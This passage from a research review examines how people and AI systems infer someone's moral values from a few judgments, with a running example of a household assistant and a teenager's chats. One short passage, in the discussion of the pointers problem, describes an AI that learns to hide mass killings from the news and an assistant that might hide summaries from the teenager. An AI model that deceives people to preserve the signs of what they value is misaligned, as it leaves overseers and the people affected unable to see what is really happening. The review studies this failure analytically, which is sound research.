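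| Share of islanders in the group that supplied the examples | Unbiased learner applies the rule to the other group | Adults who did so | Children who did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | Not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults responded to group size in the direction the theory predicts, but they applied the rule to the other group much more often than an unbiased learner would. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior that favours inclusive rules. A learner needs some such prior to generalize at all. If it gave every logically possible rule the same prior, it would settle on the smallest rule that fits the examples, which is always one that covers only the four individuals in the video.

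No single prior seems to account for the adults' answers, though. If we treat each percentage as a degree of belief, the 80% version implies prior odds of a little over 2 to 1 for the inclusive rule, the 50% version about 10 to 1, and the 20% version about 240 to 1. People were therefore less sensitive to group size than the formula predicts.

The youngest children may not have been sensitive to group size at all. Among seven- and eight-year-olds, 33% of usable responses limited the rule to the sampled group when that group was a small minority, compared with 18% when it was a large majority. For five- and six-year-olds, the figures were 8% and 15%. The children's own statements of the rule did reflect group size, more so with age. So the evidence that people learn rules this way comes mainly from adults and older children, although Nichols's theory is largely about how young children learn.

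### Where the examples come from

Another possible reason for the weak response is that some participants didn't regard the four violations as a random sample. The size principle depends on this assumption, as Maya's judgments show. Suppose that of every 100 times someone reads private messages without consent, 80 involve an adult's messages, 10 an older minor's and 10 a young child's. The age rule then forbids 80 of these, and the capacity rule forbids 90.

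If Maya's examples are random picks from what she considers wrong and what she considers fine, her two objections favour the age rule by a factor of (90/80)², or about 1.27, because it forbids 80 cases while the capacity rule forbids 90. The five-year-old's chats favour the capacity rule by a factor of 20/10, or 2, because it permits only 10 cases while the age rule permits 20. Together, the examples shift the odds toward the capacity rule by a factor of about 1.6.

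If someone else chose the cases and Maya only gave her verdicts, each rule predicts those verdicts equally well regardless of its size, so the odds don't change. A value learner that picks its own questions should therefore not apply the size principle to the answers.

Parents don't choose examples at random either. They correct what a child does, and a small child rarely has the chance to prevent someone else from stealing. So even if a rule also forbade allowing an act, children would hear few examples of that violation. The lack of such examples is therefore weaker evidence for an act-based rule than the formula implies.

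### Actions that no rule mentions

Many actions will fall outside a learner's rules, however well it interprets them. The learner can assume that an action is allowed unless a rule forbids it, which Nichols calls the principle of liberty (or natural liberty). Or it can assume that an action is forbidden unless a rule permits it, which is the principle of residual prohibition.

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, predicted that people would use the way a teacher presents rules to decide whether unmentioned actions are allowed (liberty) or forbidden (residual prohibition). A helpful teacher who lists prohibitions would presumably have mentioned any others that matter, so the rest is allowed. A teacher who lists permissions, such as the rooms a guest may use, implies that the rest is off limits. In several experiments, participants who learned prohibitions inferred liberty, and those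 who learned permissions inferred residual prohibition. Participants who learned one rule of each kind still tended to infer liberty, but less so when the action could cause harm.

When a machine can do things that no one has done before, the choice between these defaults can matter more than any particular rule. Nobody has forbidden Maya's assistant to summarize a sixteen-year-old's chats, so it may do so under liberty. Residual prohibition would prevent this, but it would also rule out many harmless actions that nobody thought to permit.

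Silence is also evidence of permission only if the teacher thought of the action. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Maya objects to an action, and a 90% chance that she would have mentioned it if she did. If she hasn't mentioned it, the probability that she accepts it rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 0.91. But if the action never occurred to her, her silence is no evidence and the probability stays at 0.5. A machine that copied the human preference for liberty would be overconfident that actions the teacher never considered are permitted. Copying people's greater caution about potentially harmful actions would help, provided that the machine could recognize the harm.

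### What if everyone felt free to do it?

People can also work out a verdict where they have no rule. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied a method they call universalization, which is to ask what would happen if everyone felt free to act in a certain way. In their model, the probability that someone judges an action acceptable is

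P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here n is the number of people who would act if they felt free to. U(n) is total welfare if they all did, and U(0) is total welfare if nobody did. τ measures how strongly the difference between U(n) and U(0) affects the judgment, and β is a general leaning toward one verdict. If τ is 2 and β is 0, an action has a 12% chance of seeming acceptable when total welfare would fall by 1 if all n people took it.

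To test this, the researchers told participants about 20 people on holiday by a lake. A new hook catches far more fish. If fewer than three people use it, there is no harm, but if more than seven do, the fish die out. John wants to use it, and he knows nobody else will. When the others had no interest in the hook, 76% of participants thought it was acceptable for John to use it. When the others wanted to use it but held back to protect the fish, only 44% did. John's choice has the same consequences in both versions.

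Participants might have inferred from the others' restraint that there was a norm against the hook. In a further study, the others always refused the hook out of loyalty to traditional fishing. When widespread use would destroy the fish, 51% of participants found John's use of the hook acceptable, compared with 93% when widespread use would do no damage. This is good evidence that people considered the hypothetical consequences of widespread use.

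Not everyone reasons this way, even in cases designed to encourage it. When Levine and colleagues varied the number of interested people, 55% of participants always accepted John's action and 18% never did. The remaining 27% changed their verdict with the number, mostly where it crossed the threshold for harm. Children aged four to eleven judged similar stories, such as one about taking a stone from a shared path. Of the 180 who judged two stories, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction, 11 changed it in the opposite direction, and the other 143 did not change it.

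Universalization also requires an inductive bias. Levine and colleagues ask whether the rule to universalize is "everybody may use the hook" or "everybody named John may use the hook", which is Goodman's problem again. In Maya's case, we could imagine all parents feeling free to get summaries of their children's chats, or only parents who fear their child is in danger, and the results could be very different.

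For a machine, the question may not be hypothetical. If a company installs the same assistant in a million homes and it decides to summarize teenagers' chats in one, it will probably do the same in all of them. Summaries in one home might do little harm, but if most homes had them, teenagers might have nowhere to write to a friend in confidence.

### When people accept breaking a rule

Similar reasoning seems to help people decide when to make exceptions to existing rules. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) analysed 301 people's answers to 25 scenarios about cutting in line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. For example, one customer wants to replace a dropped spoon, and another wants to buy a second soda.

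A line is meant to share out a service fairly, which may be why a customer who has already waited for soup can skip it to replace a dropped spoon. Awad and colleagues found that a simple exception for people who don't want the main service could not explain the verdicts, which varied by degrees across scenarios instead of dividing into clear yeses and noes. That exception would also turn away a diabetic who urgently needs sugar and admit someone with a list of questions about next week's catering order.

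Participants also rated how each act of cutting in line would affect the people involved, and how things would go if everyone in that situation did the same. The second rating correlated most strongly with their verdicts. This correlation is weaker evidence for universalization than the fishing studies, because people who already disapproved may have imagined worse consequences.

Awad and colleagues conclude that the usual ways to give machines moral constraints will miss some exceptions. An explicit rule can be too general for an unusual case, and a system that learns from examples can fail when the exception is unlike anything in its training data. For example, if the sixteen-year-old's messages mention a plan to run away that night, Maya might want the assistant to tell the parents, even if she normally objects to summaries. The assistant could not infer this from her four judgments or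 the capacity rule.

### What a machine would gain by copying people

Psychologists disagree about where people's biases come from. Nichols and colleagues contrast their account with theories that emotions produce these moral distinctions, and with theories that people are born with a moral grammar, similar to the innate grammar Noam Chomsky proposed for language. The training experiments show that the bias toward act-based rules can change, but this doesn't prove the bias is learned, since an innate bias could also change with experience. Studies of adults can't easily settle the question, because adults have already spent decades among mostly act-based rules.

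If people learn these biases from the rules around them, a machine might learn them from similar examples, but if the biases depend on emotions or innate structure, the examples may not be enough. May suggests that AI could test this, since a machine's failure to learn moral rules under the conditions children face would be evidence against Nichols's view.

Wherever these biases come from, sharing them would help a machine understand instructions. When Maya tells someone not to read her letters, she relies on the listener to infer the rest of the rule as people usually do. A machine that inferred a different rule could follow her words and still do something she didn't expect.

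Sharing people's inductive biases would not make a model's values good. Learners who reason soundly from statistical evidence can still acquire a bad rule if the people around them teach it. Partington and colleagues mention a report that the Mbuti of central Africa considered it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. A child whose only examples of wrongful theft were within the group could rationally infer the same rule. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues more generally that philosophers need to give reasons for trusting their moral intuitions, even if a sophisticated learning process produced them.

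People can also change a rule as they pass it on. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025), participants read that purple berries were unsafe for Glerks because they were poisonous, and wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child. The next participants learned from these messages and wrote their own, and this continued for four generations. The researchers did the same with four other dangers, such as caves with tigers.

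The messages increasingly left out the reason and kept only the command, as in "Don't eat the purple berries." On a scale from 1 to 6, agreement that the action was forbidden rose from 3.48 among people who had only read the original text to 4.32 in the fourth generation. A machine with the same tendency could turn Maya's warnings into prohibitions. If she tells it not to open a cabinet because the hinge is broken, and it remembers only the command, it will leave the cabinet shut even after someone repairs the hinge.

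## Can unseen values be worked out from a person's reasons?

Maya wanted the cabinet left shut because its hinge was broken. A machine that stored this reason would be able to infer that it can open the cabinet once somebody has repaired the hinge. Reasons might also help with cases she has never considered. If the machine had a record of what Maya hopes to protect when she objects to snooping, it could work out whether a new action threatens the same thing, even if the action looks nothing like the ones she has judged.

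### Inferring beliefs and desires together

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what people do from their mental states. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) models how people do this. One action can fit several combinations of beliefs and desires, so an observer has to infer both together.

Their model infers a person's beliefs and desires from their actions by running a model of planning in reverse. It assumes that a person updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and tends to choose the actions that best satisfy their desires, given those beliefs. For each combination of beliefs and desires, the model calculates how probable the person's actions would be. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each combination given those actions.

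In the researchers' experiment, a hungry student looks for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. He can see a Korean truck in one spot, but a building hides the other. He walks past the Korean truck, finds a Lebanese truck behind the building and goes back to the Korean one. It seems he was hoping for a third truck, the Mexican one, which is in neither spot.

To simplify, suppose the student likes either the Korean or the Mexican truck best, and either thinks the Mexican truck may be behind the building or thinks it isn't. The four combinations start out equally probable. If he prefers the Mexican truck and thinks it may be there, he walks past the Korean one with probability 0.9. Otherwise, he does so with probability 0.05. Seeing him walk past is evidence of both his preference and his belief, because it raises the probability that he prefers the Mexican truck and thinks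 it may be there from 0.25 to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.05), or about 0.86.

Sixteen participants watched animations of such walks and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find behind the building. The table shows how closely their average ratings correlated with the full model and with two simpler ones.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 |
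| The student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| The student's beliefs never change | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Most of the full model's largest errors came from walks where the student took a needlessly long route. The model can't explain such a route as rational, and it would have similar trouble with Maya's late-night lapses. It relies on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, that people are fairly good at pursuing what they want.

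In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) extended the approach to infer what a person has seen as well. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that proposes a model of this kind for a new situation and adjusts it automatically.

### From some values to others

De Font-Reaulx argues that a learner can use the same method to infer values from other values. His argument runs as follows:

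1. People value many outcomes as means to other outcomes. In an example he takes from Hume, a man exercises to stay healthy and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain.
2. How much someone values a means depends on how much they value the end and how much they believe the means contributes to it.
3. A learner can discover some of a person's ends, and some of their beliefs about causes, from what they do and say.
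4. The learner can therefore predict how the person would value an outcome they have never considered, from the effects they would expect it to have.

People seem to infer others' unseen values easily from their likely reasons. De Font-Reaulx doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health and bodily integrity. Similarly, we can infer that people would not want an unprecedented catastrophe, because they would expect it to destroy things they already value.

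He also cites neuroscience studies that explain motivation by calculations of expected value. These support the general picture but don't establish that any particular value, such as Maya's objection to snooping, is a means to something else.

His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, meaning its value apart from its effects, and the xᵢ are the outcomes it affects. With ¬ for "not", the impact of o on an outcome x is

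Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

The first bracket is the expected value with o and the second is the expected value without it. The probabilities are the person's own.

In the flu shot example, suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 4% with the vaccine and 10% without. The expected values are −4 and −10, so the impact of being vaccinated is +6. If a sore arm gives the vaccination an intrinsic value of −1, its total value is 5. If she were already immune, the impact would be 0 and the total value would be −1, so she would have no reason to get the shot.

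The probabilities should describe what would happen if someone caused the outcome. If Miriam thinks vaccinated people catch the flu less often partly because they are more careful, that part of the difference doesn't count. The sum should also include only direct effects, because the value of avoiding the flu already includes the value of its effects, such as being able to work.

### What a plain utility function leaves out

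A utility function could assign the right numbers to being vaccinated and being free of flu without recording that Miriam wants the vaccine in order to avoid flu. It would then not help predict how she would value a new nasal spray. Given that she expects the spray to reduce her risk to 5%, a learner can use the formula to calculate an impact of +5.

De Font-Reaulx thinks inverse reinforcement learning often has this problem. A machine that sees Miriam get the shot may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have no basis for inferring that she wants to avoid the flu, and it might arrange another shot even if she were immune.

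The missing piece is a model of Miriam's beliefs about what causes what. This model and a utility function that covers only her ends would together give the same predictions as the formula. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent plans with a model of the world, already has the basic tools for this.

### If Maya objects because snooping damages trust

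Suppose Maya says she objects to snooping because it damages trust. This reason fits her four judgments. A spouse or an employee would feel betrayed, but a five-year-old doesn't expect privacy, and the friend has permission to read the diary.

To predict her view of the assistant's summaries, we need to know what she thinks they would do. Say she values intact trust between the parents and the sixteen-year-old at 20 points more than broken trust, and thinks the summaries would raise the chance of breaking it from 0.1 to 0.5. Their effect on trust is then −0.4 × 20 = −8. If she also thinks they would reduce the chance of serious harm to the teenager from 0.02 to 0.01, and gives such harm a value of −300, their effect on safety is 0.01 × 300 = +3. The total is −5, so she would object.

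If the messages mention a plan to run away that night, telling the parents might reduce the chance of serious harm from 0.30 to 0.05. That impact of +75 easily outweighs the damage to trust. The capacity rule could not have produced this exception. Her reason also helps decide whether a machine counts as a reader. A teenager would probably feel betrayed by a summary sent to the parents but not by a spam filter.

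### The ends are underdetermined too

If nobody had asked Maya for her reason, the learner would have had to guess it. Her four judgments fit at least two others.

| Why Maya objects to snooping | A summary the teenager finds out about | A summary the teenager never finds out about |
|---|---|---|
| It damages trust | Wrong | Fine |
| People who can manage their own affairs should control who reads their messages | Wrong | Wrong |
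| The reader may use the messages against the writer | Fine | Fine |

The last row assumes that Maya thinks the parents mean well, so the learner's evidence leaves her ends underdetermined too. Moving the problem from outcomes to ends still helps, because each end affects many outcomes and one question about it can settle many cases.

Some predictions also hold for almost any plausible set of ends. A catastrophe would damage trust, independence and safety, so a learner doesn't need to know which of the three Maya cares about most. De Font-Reaulx's argument is therefore strongest for outcomes that threaten nearly everything people value, and weaker for the teenager's chats, where Maya's ends conflict and small changes in their weights can reverse the verdict.

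### Whose model of the world?

The formula also needs Maya's beliefs about trust. She can't observe trust directly, so she infers it from signs, such as whether the teenager still talks at dinner. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most human values concern latent variables like trust, which people infer from what they see and hear. People also want the variables themselves to turn out well, not just their estimates of them.

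In one of his examples, an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks worlds low if mass graves appear in the news, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI learns to keep mass killings out of the news. Similarly, an assistant that learned to maintain the signs of trust in Maya's family might hide the summaries from the teenager.

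The pointers problem is to find what in the real world, if anything, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model of the world. For example, someone may value the happiness of ghosts, which don't exist. An AI that adopted this person's model would make bad predictions, but an AI that used a better model might find nothing in it that matches "ghost". Wentworth thinks many concepts do correspond to real patterns. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognize that trees have a lot in common.

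A person's model of the world may also be unable to represent a new outcome. Wentworth notes that genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's worldview. If Maya doesn't know that an assistant can store and combine years of messages, she has no expectations about the effects that a learner could put into the formula. The learner would have to predict what she would believe after the technology was explained to her, and the way it explains the technology could affect the answer.

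### Values that rest on false beliefs

A person's beliefs may be clear but wrong. De Font-Reaulx asks what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it has negligible effects on their health. Suppose the pleasure of smoking has a value of 3 for this person, serious illness has a value of −100, and they think smoking raises the risk of illness by one percentage point. Smoking then has a value of 2 for them. If it actually raises the risk by 20 percentage points, the corrected value is −17.

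The person's own beliefs better predict what they will choose, but accurate beliefs may give a better idea of what they would endorse. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should serve what the person would choose or what they would endorse. If the AI can talk to the person, telling them about the risks of smoking seems better than helping them smoke in ignorance or secretly hiding their cigarettes.

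The correction also assumes that the desire to smoke depends on the belief that smoking is harmless. For some smokers, the desire may instead produce the belief. If so, a smoker who learned the truth might find another justification and keep smoking, and the corrected value of −17 would not describe anyone's actual preferences.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Many psychologists think people often judge by quick intuition and supply reasons afterwards. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) summarizes this view and adds that people may not be able to recall all their values when making a judgment, so even a sincere reason may be incomplete. Consistent with this view, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on a moral dilemma did not influence people more when it came with an argument.

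There is also good evidence that people know something about how they choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights correlated with those implied by their choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices estimated the weights less accurately, so participants were probably not just inferring them from their own behaviour.

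About half of the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations still averaged 0.75 and 0.82 among the rest. A more important limitation is that the researchers supplied the list of attributes. Maya may be able to say how much trust matters to her compared with safety, even if she can't explain unprompted why she objects to snooping.

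Some preferences may also be hard to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models trained directly on texts and people's judgments of them with models limited to criteria that can be written down. In law and journalism, written criteria captured at least 85% of the shared preference that the researchers could predict. In creative writing and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. These figures describe groups' preferences about the quality of texts, so they may not apply to one person's moral judgments.

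### Do reasons improve predictions?

In *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*, Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people 30 questions from opinion surveys and collected their reasons for the first nine answers. GPT-4 then predicted the other 21 answers.

| Information about each person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographics and nine answers | 39.4% |
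| The same, plus the best set of reasons invented by a language model | 46.7% |
| The same, plus the person's own reasons | 48.5% |

The difference between invented and real reasons was not statistically significant. The invented reasons contained no new information about the person, because the model wrote them from the demographics and answers it already had. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from helping GPT-4 interpret the answers rather than from learning why people gave them. A stronger model might need less of this help.

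Interviews about a person's life have been less useful for predicting moral choices. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults, who then answered 25 dilemmas. GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0% of their answers from the full transcripts, compared with 39.2% when it knew nothing about the person. Always guessing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time.

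To find out why, the researchers had another model check the transcripts. For 85% of the wrong predictions it examined, it found nothing that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. Only nine of 782 person-question pairs had an explicit statement about that kind of situation. The interviews did contain information about the participants, since they helped GPT-5 guess personality types. But general values like loyalty or honesty rarely settle a choice between them. The study is small, and it isn't a direct test of de Font-Reaulx's proposal because the interviews did not systematically collect the causal beliefs his formula requires.

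*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports more success in predicting consumers' reactions to advertising. The researchers built digital twins, which are language models given extensive data about one person and asked to answer as that person would. Twins based on interviews about the product and brand did better than twins based on demographics alone. Adding a person's response to one similar task also improved the predictions of ratings. But the researchers found from the explanations that people relied more on quick reactions, while their twins deliberated. A twin of Maya might likewise give a careful argument about trust where she would find the summary creepy.

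A learner can check a person's verdicts and reasons against each other. Liscio (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, estimates people's values from their choices and written motivations, and asks them about conflicts between the two. Addressing these conflicts improved the estimates. For example, if Maya says that snooping is wrong because it damages trust, but also objects to a summary the teenager would never discover, trust can't be her only reason. The learner could ask her what else is wrong with the summary.

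## How do language models extend a person's values from examples in a prompt?

A learner that uses Maya's reasons needs a model of what she thinks causes what, and the learners in earlier sections needed a kernel or a list of features. With a language model, we can instead write her four judgments in a prompt, describe the new case, which is the assistant's summary of the sixteen-year-old's chats, and ask what she would say. The examples change the model's prediction without changing its weights. Nobody specified the assumptions the model uses to extend the examples to the new case, so researchers have had to infer them from theory and experiments.

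### Guessing what kind of text this is

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. OpenAI didn't train GPT-3 to learn from lists of examples, so its ability to do so was surprising. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace this ability to the coherence of ordinary documents. A short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts the next word better if it has worked out that it is reading a biography, so training rewards this kind of inference. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that shapes a document its concept. The model's prediction is then

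P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt), summed over all concepts

A learner with the age rule and the capacity rule combines their predictions in the same way. Here concepts replace the rules, and the prior depends on how common each concept is in the training text. The inference is implicit because the network has no list of concepts. For Maya, the concept would be something like the kind of person who makes these four judgments.

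A prompt full of examples differs from ordinary text. A biography, for instance, doesn't jump from "German" to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of text, that predictions still become optimal as examples accumulate, under certain conditions. The concept behind the prompt must occur in the training text, and each example must do more to distinguish that concept from its rivals than the unusual format does to obscure it. Maya's judgments could fail to meet both conditions, because her combination of views may be rare in writing and none of her four judgments separates the age rule from the capacity rule.

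Maya's wording might help, though. Xie and colleagues also proved that when the examples can't fully separate the concepts, errors decrease as each example gets longer, because the description of a case, as well as the answer, carries information. If Maya writes that a five-year-old "can't look after herself online", a language model could take this as a sign of the capacity rule that a learner recording only her verdicts would miss.

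Language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Under this property, the learner's current prediction equals the average prediction it expects to make after the next example. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that Maya's next neighbour objects to snooping. If an objection would raise its prediction for the neighbour after that to 0.7, and an acceptance would lower it to 0.45, the average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6, which matches the current prediction. If the two figures were 0.8 and 0.5, the average would be 0.68, and the model's predictions would be inconsistent. Bayesian inference still seems to be a useful approximation of in-context learning, though its accuracy may vary by task.

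### Memorizing and generalizing

Whether in-context learning counts as Bayesian also depends on which prior is meant. For *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three kinds of task. In one, the network saw balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next ball. All its training sequences came from a limited number of urns, whose colour mixtures the researchers had chosen at random.

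The networks' behaviour mostly matched one of two strategies. A memorizing predictor treats any urn as one of the training urns and infers which one from the draws. A generalizing predictor treats any mixture as possible. Suppose there are two colours and only two training urns, one 90% red and the other 10% red. After 7 red balls in 10 draws, the odds are 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1 in favour of the first urn, so the memorizing predictor gives a probability of 0.90 that the next ball is red. The generalizing predictor gives (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.67. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they start from different priors.

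Memorizing fits the training data better, but it is more complex because the network has to store every urn. Wurgaft and colleagues model the choice between the two strategies as a trade-off:

log odds of memorizing = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorizing fits the training data, and ΔK is how much more complex memorizing is. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. They fitted γ, α and a third constant, which sets how much complexity counts, to the networks' behaviour.

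For example, suppose α is 0.5, γ × ΔL is 0.1 and ΔK is 50. After 10,000 training steps the log odds of memorizing are 10 − 50, or −40, so the network generalizes. After 250,000 steps the two terms are equal, and after a million the log odds are +50, so it memorizes. Real networks also switch in this way, and can lose their earlier ability to handle new tasks. Training on more urns delays the switch because there is more to memorize. Wider networks memorized more, as if the penalty for complexity were smaller.

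The formula used only three fitted constants to predict how far a network's behaviour would lean toward memorizing, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 across the three kinds of task. This is strong evidence about small networks that learn one kind of task and are tested on sequences like those in their training. But language models learn from far more varied data and may use many other strategies.

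If something similar happens with people's opinions, a model that memorizes would treat Maya as one of the types of people in its training data. It could mistake someone who agrees with privacy campaigners on seven questions out of ten for a campaigner who answered the other three carelessly. A model that generalizes would allow for a person with a new combination of views. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula gives some reason for optimism, because internet text has a huge number of writers. The formula implies that generalization could last however long training continues when there are so many tasks that the two strategies make nearly the same predictions.

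### A prior that comes from text

A language model's prior combines three biases that earlier sections treated separately. Training favours simple solutions, as in the trade-off between fit and complexity. Some cases are more similar than others in the model's internal representations, so these representations act partly like a kernel. The training text also contains many people's opinions, so a model can learn which views tend to go together, much as a hierarchical model learns overhypotheses.

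These biases can lead to different conclusions about Maya. The shortest rule might be about age, the most similar case might be the employer reading staff's email, and people who write about teenagers' privacy, who may differ from Maya's neighbours, might mostly oppose monitoring. Nobody can read the balance between these biases from the weights, so researchers give models tasks in which different biases would lead to different answers.

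In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested how language models extend numerical examples in a prompt. They generated random functions from Gaussian processes with known kernels, showed a model up to 49 noisy points from a function, and asked it for the value at another point. The main tests used Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models' errors were generally close to those of a Gaussian process that used the right kernel, and much smaller than expected from copying the value of the nearest known point.

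To measure the models' bias, the researchers calculated how probable each prediction would be under Gaussian processes with different kernels. For functions with one input, the predictions best fitted a rough kernel, which allows values to change abruptly between nearby points. In this kernel, similarity falls exponentially with distance, as in Shepard's law. For functions with three or four inputs, the predictions best fitted a very smooth kernel. People seem to expect smooth functions in all these settings.

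The result for one input is less certain than it looks. A rough kernel makes a wide range of predictions plausible, so even a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel appears rough in this test. After Akata and colleagues corrected for this, smoother kernels fitted better in some cases. But in the models' predictions, similarity still seemed to fade over short distances. If similarity falls exponentially with distance, two cases 2 units apart have a similarity of 0.78 with a length scale of 8 but only 0.14 with a length scale of 1. A model with the shorter scale would learn little about a sixteen-year-old from Maya's judgment about a five-year-old. That might make it suitably cautious, but it would also need many more examples. Nobody knows yet whether a bias about numerical functions carries over to moral judgments.

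### Do models generalize categories as people do?

Researchers have also tested language models on category-based induction, such as inferring that all bears have a property because grizzly bears do. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 11 of the patterns Osherson and colleagues had described. The first experiment used 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles, and asked 110 people and both models to choose the stronger argument in a pair.

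Like people, GPT-4 generally treated arguments as stronger when the animals were similar, when the known animal was typical, when the conclusion was narrow, and when there were more examples from the same category. GPT-3.5 mostly did not show these patterns, and its answers often seemed to depend on the order of the arguments. GPT-4 also treated varied examples as stronger support for general conclusions about mammals and birds. The people in this experiment did not, which contradicts the classic diversity effect, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4 was less human-like here.

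People and GPT-4 differed most clearly on examples that should weaken an argument. If flies have some property, bees may have it too, but the case for bees is weaker if orangutans also have the property, because it is then probably not specific to insects. People showed this pattern in two of the three domains, while GPT-4 strongly preferred the argument with the extra example in all three. Its written explanations often included the claim that more examples make a conclusion stronger.

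Han and colleagues suggest that people assume a helpful speaker chose the examples. A speaker making a point about insects, for instance, wouldn't mention orangutans. GPT-4 may not have considered how the examples came about. This also affects what Maya's judgments imply. If she volunteers that parents may read a five-year-old's chats, she may be telling us where the exception for children ends, and a model that treats her remark as one more data point would miss that.

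In a second experiment, 610 people rated the strength of individual arguments. For conclusions about a particular animal, GPT-4's ratings matched people's almost as well as the similarity-coverage model did when it used human similarity ratings. For arguments from one mammal to all mammals, GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's, and GPT-3.5 did better. The researchers suspect that training GPT-4 on human feedback made it reluctant to go beyond established facts. Both models are more than three years old, so current models may not share these failures.

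### Do models look for the simplest explanation?

Sun and Saparov (2025) tested newer models in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* They gave models invented worlds with some facts missing and asked for hypotheses to explain a set of observations. For example, a model told that Amy, Sally and Polly are all cats and all cute should infer that all cats are cute. The actual test uses made-up words for the categories, so models can't rely on prior knowledge of cats.

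A set of hypotheses has weak accuracy if it explains every observation, and strong accuracy if it also matches the simplest explanation. A third measure gives partial credit by dividing the average number of times each of the model's hypotheses is used in an explanation by the same average for the simplest set. In one of the researchers' examples, the simplest set has three hypotheses, each used three times. A model that proposes five hypotheses, used ten times in total, averages two uses per hypothesis and scores 2/3.

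All the models scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy in simple worlds with one missing fact. In larger worlds with several missing facts, they often explained everything without finding the simplest explanation. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 did much better than the older Llama3-70B. Their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect in the smaller worlds, but their strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the worlds grew.

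One common error was to repeat an observation as a hypothesis. For Maya, a model making this error would conclude that she objects to reading a spouse's letters and to employers reading email. Both are true, but neither helps with the assistant's summary. The test measures the explanations that models write, and a model might make better predictions than its explanation would support. The error is still a concern for methods that ask a model to describe a person's values in words.

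### How later training changes the prior

Most people use language models that have been further trained to follow instructions, which can make them worse at adapting to examples. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that such models have trouble with in-context steerability, the ability to match a particular person or source from examples in the prompt. In all ten comparisons of Gemma and Qwen models, the instruction-tuned version was also less well calibrated than the pretrained one, meaning its probabilities were a worse guide to how often it would be right. This makes it harder to decide when to ask the person about their values instead of relying on the model's prediction.

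The proposed remedy is to train models on many tasks where they must infer from examples whose judgments, or what kind of output, they should match. On tasks from new data sources, models trained this way usually matched the accuracy of pretrained models, and they gave higher probabilities to the right answers in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) built on this method to make a system that predicted individuals' subjective judgments better than all earlier ones.

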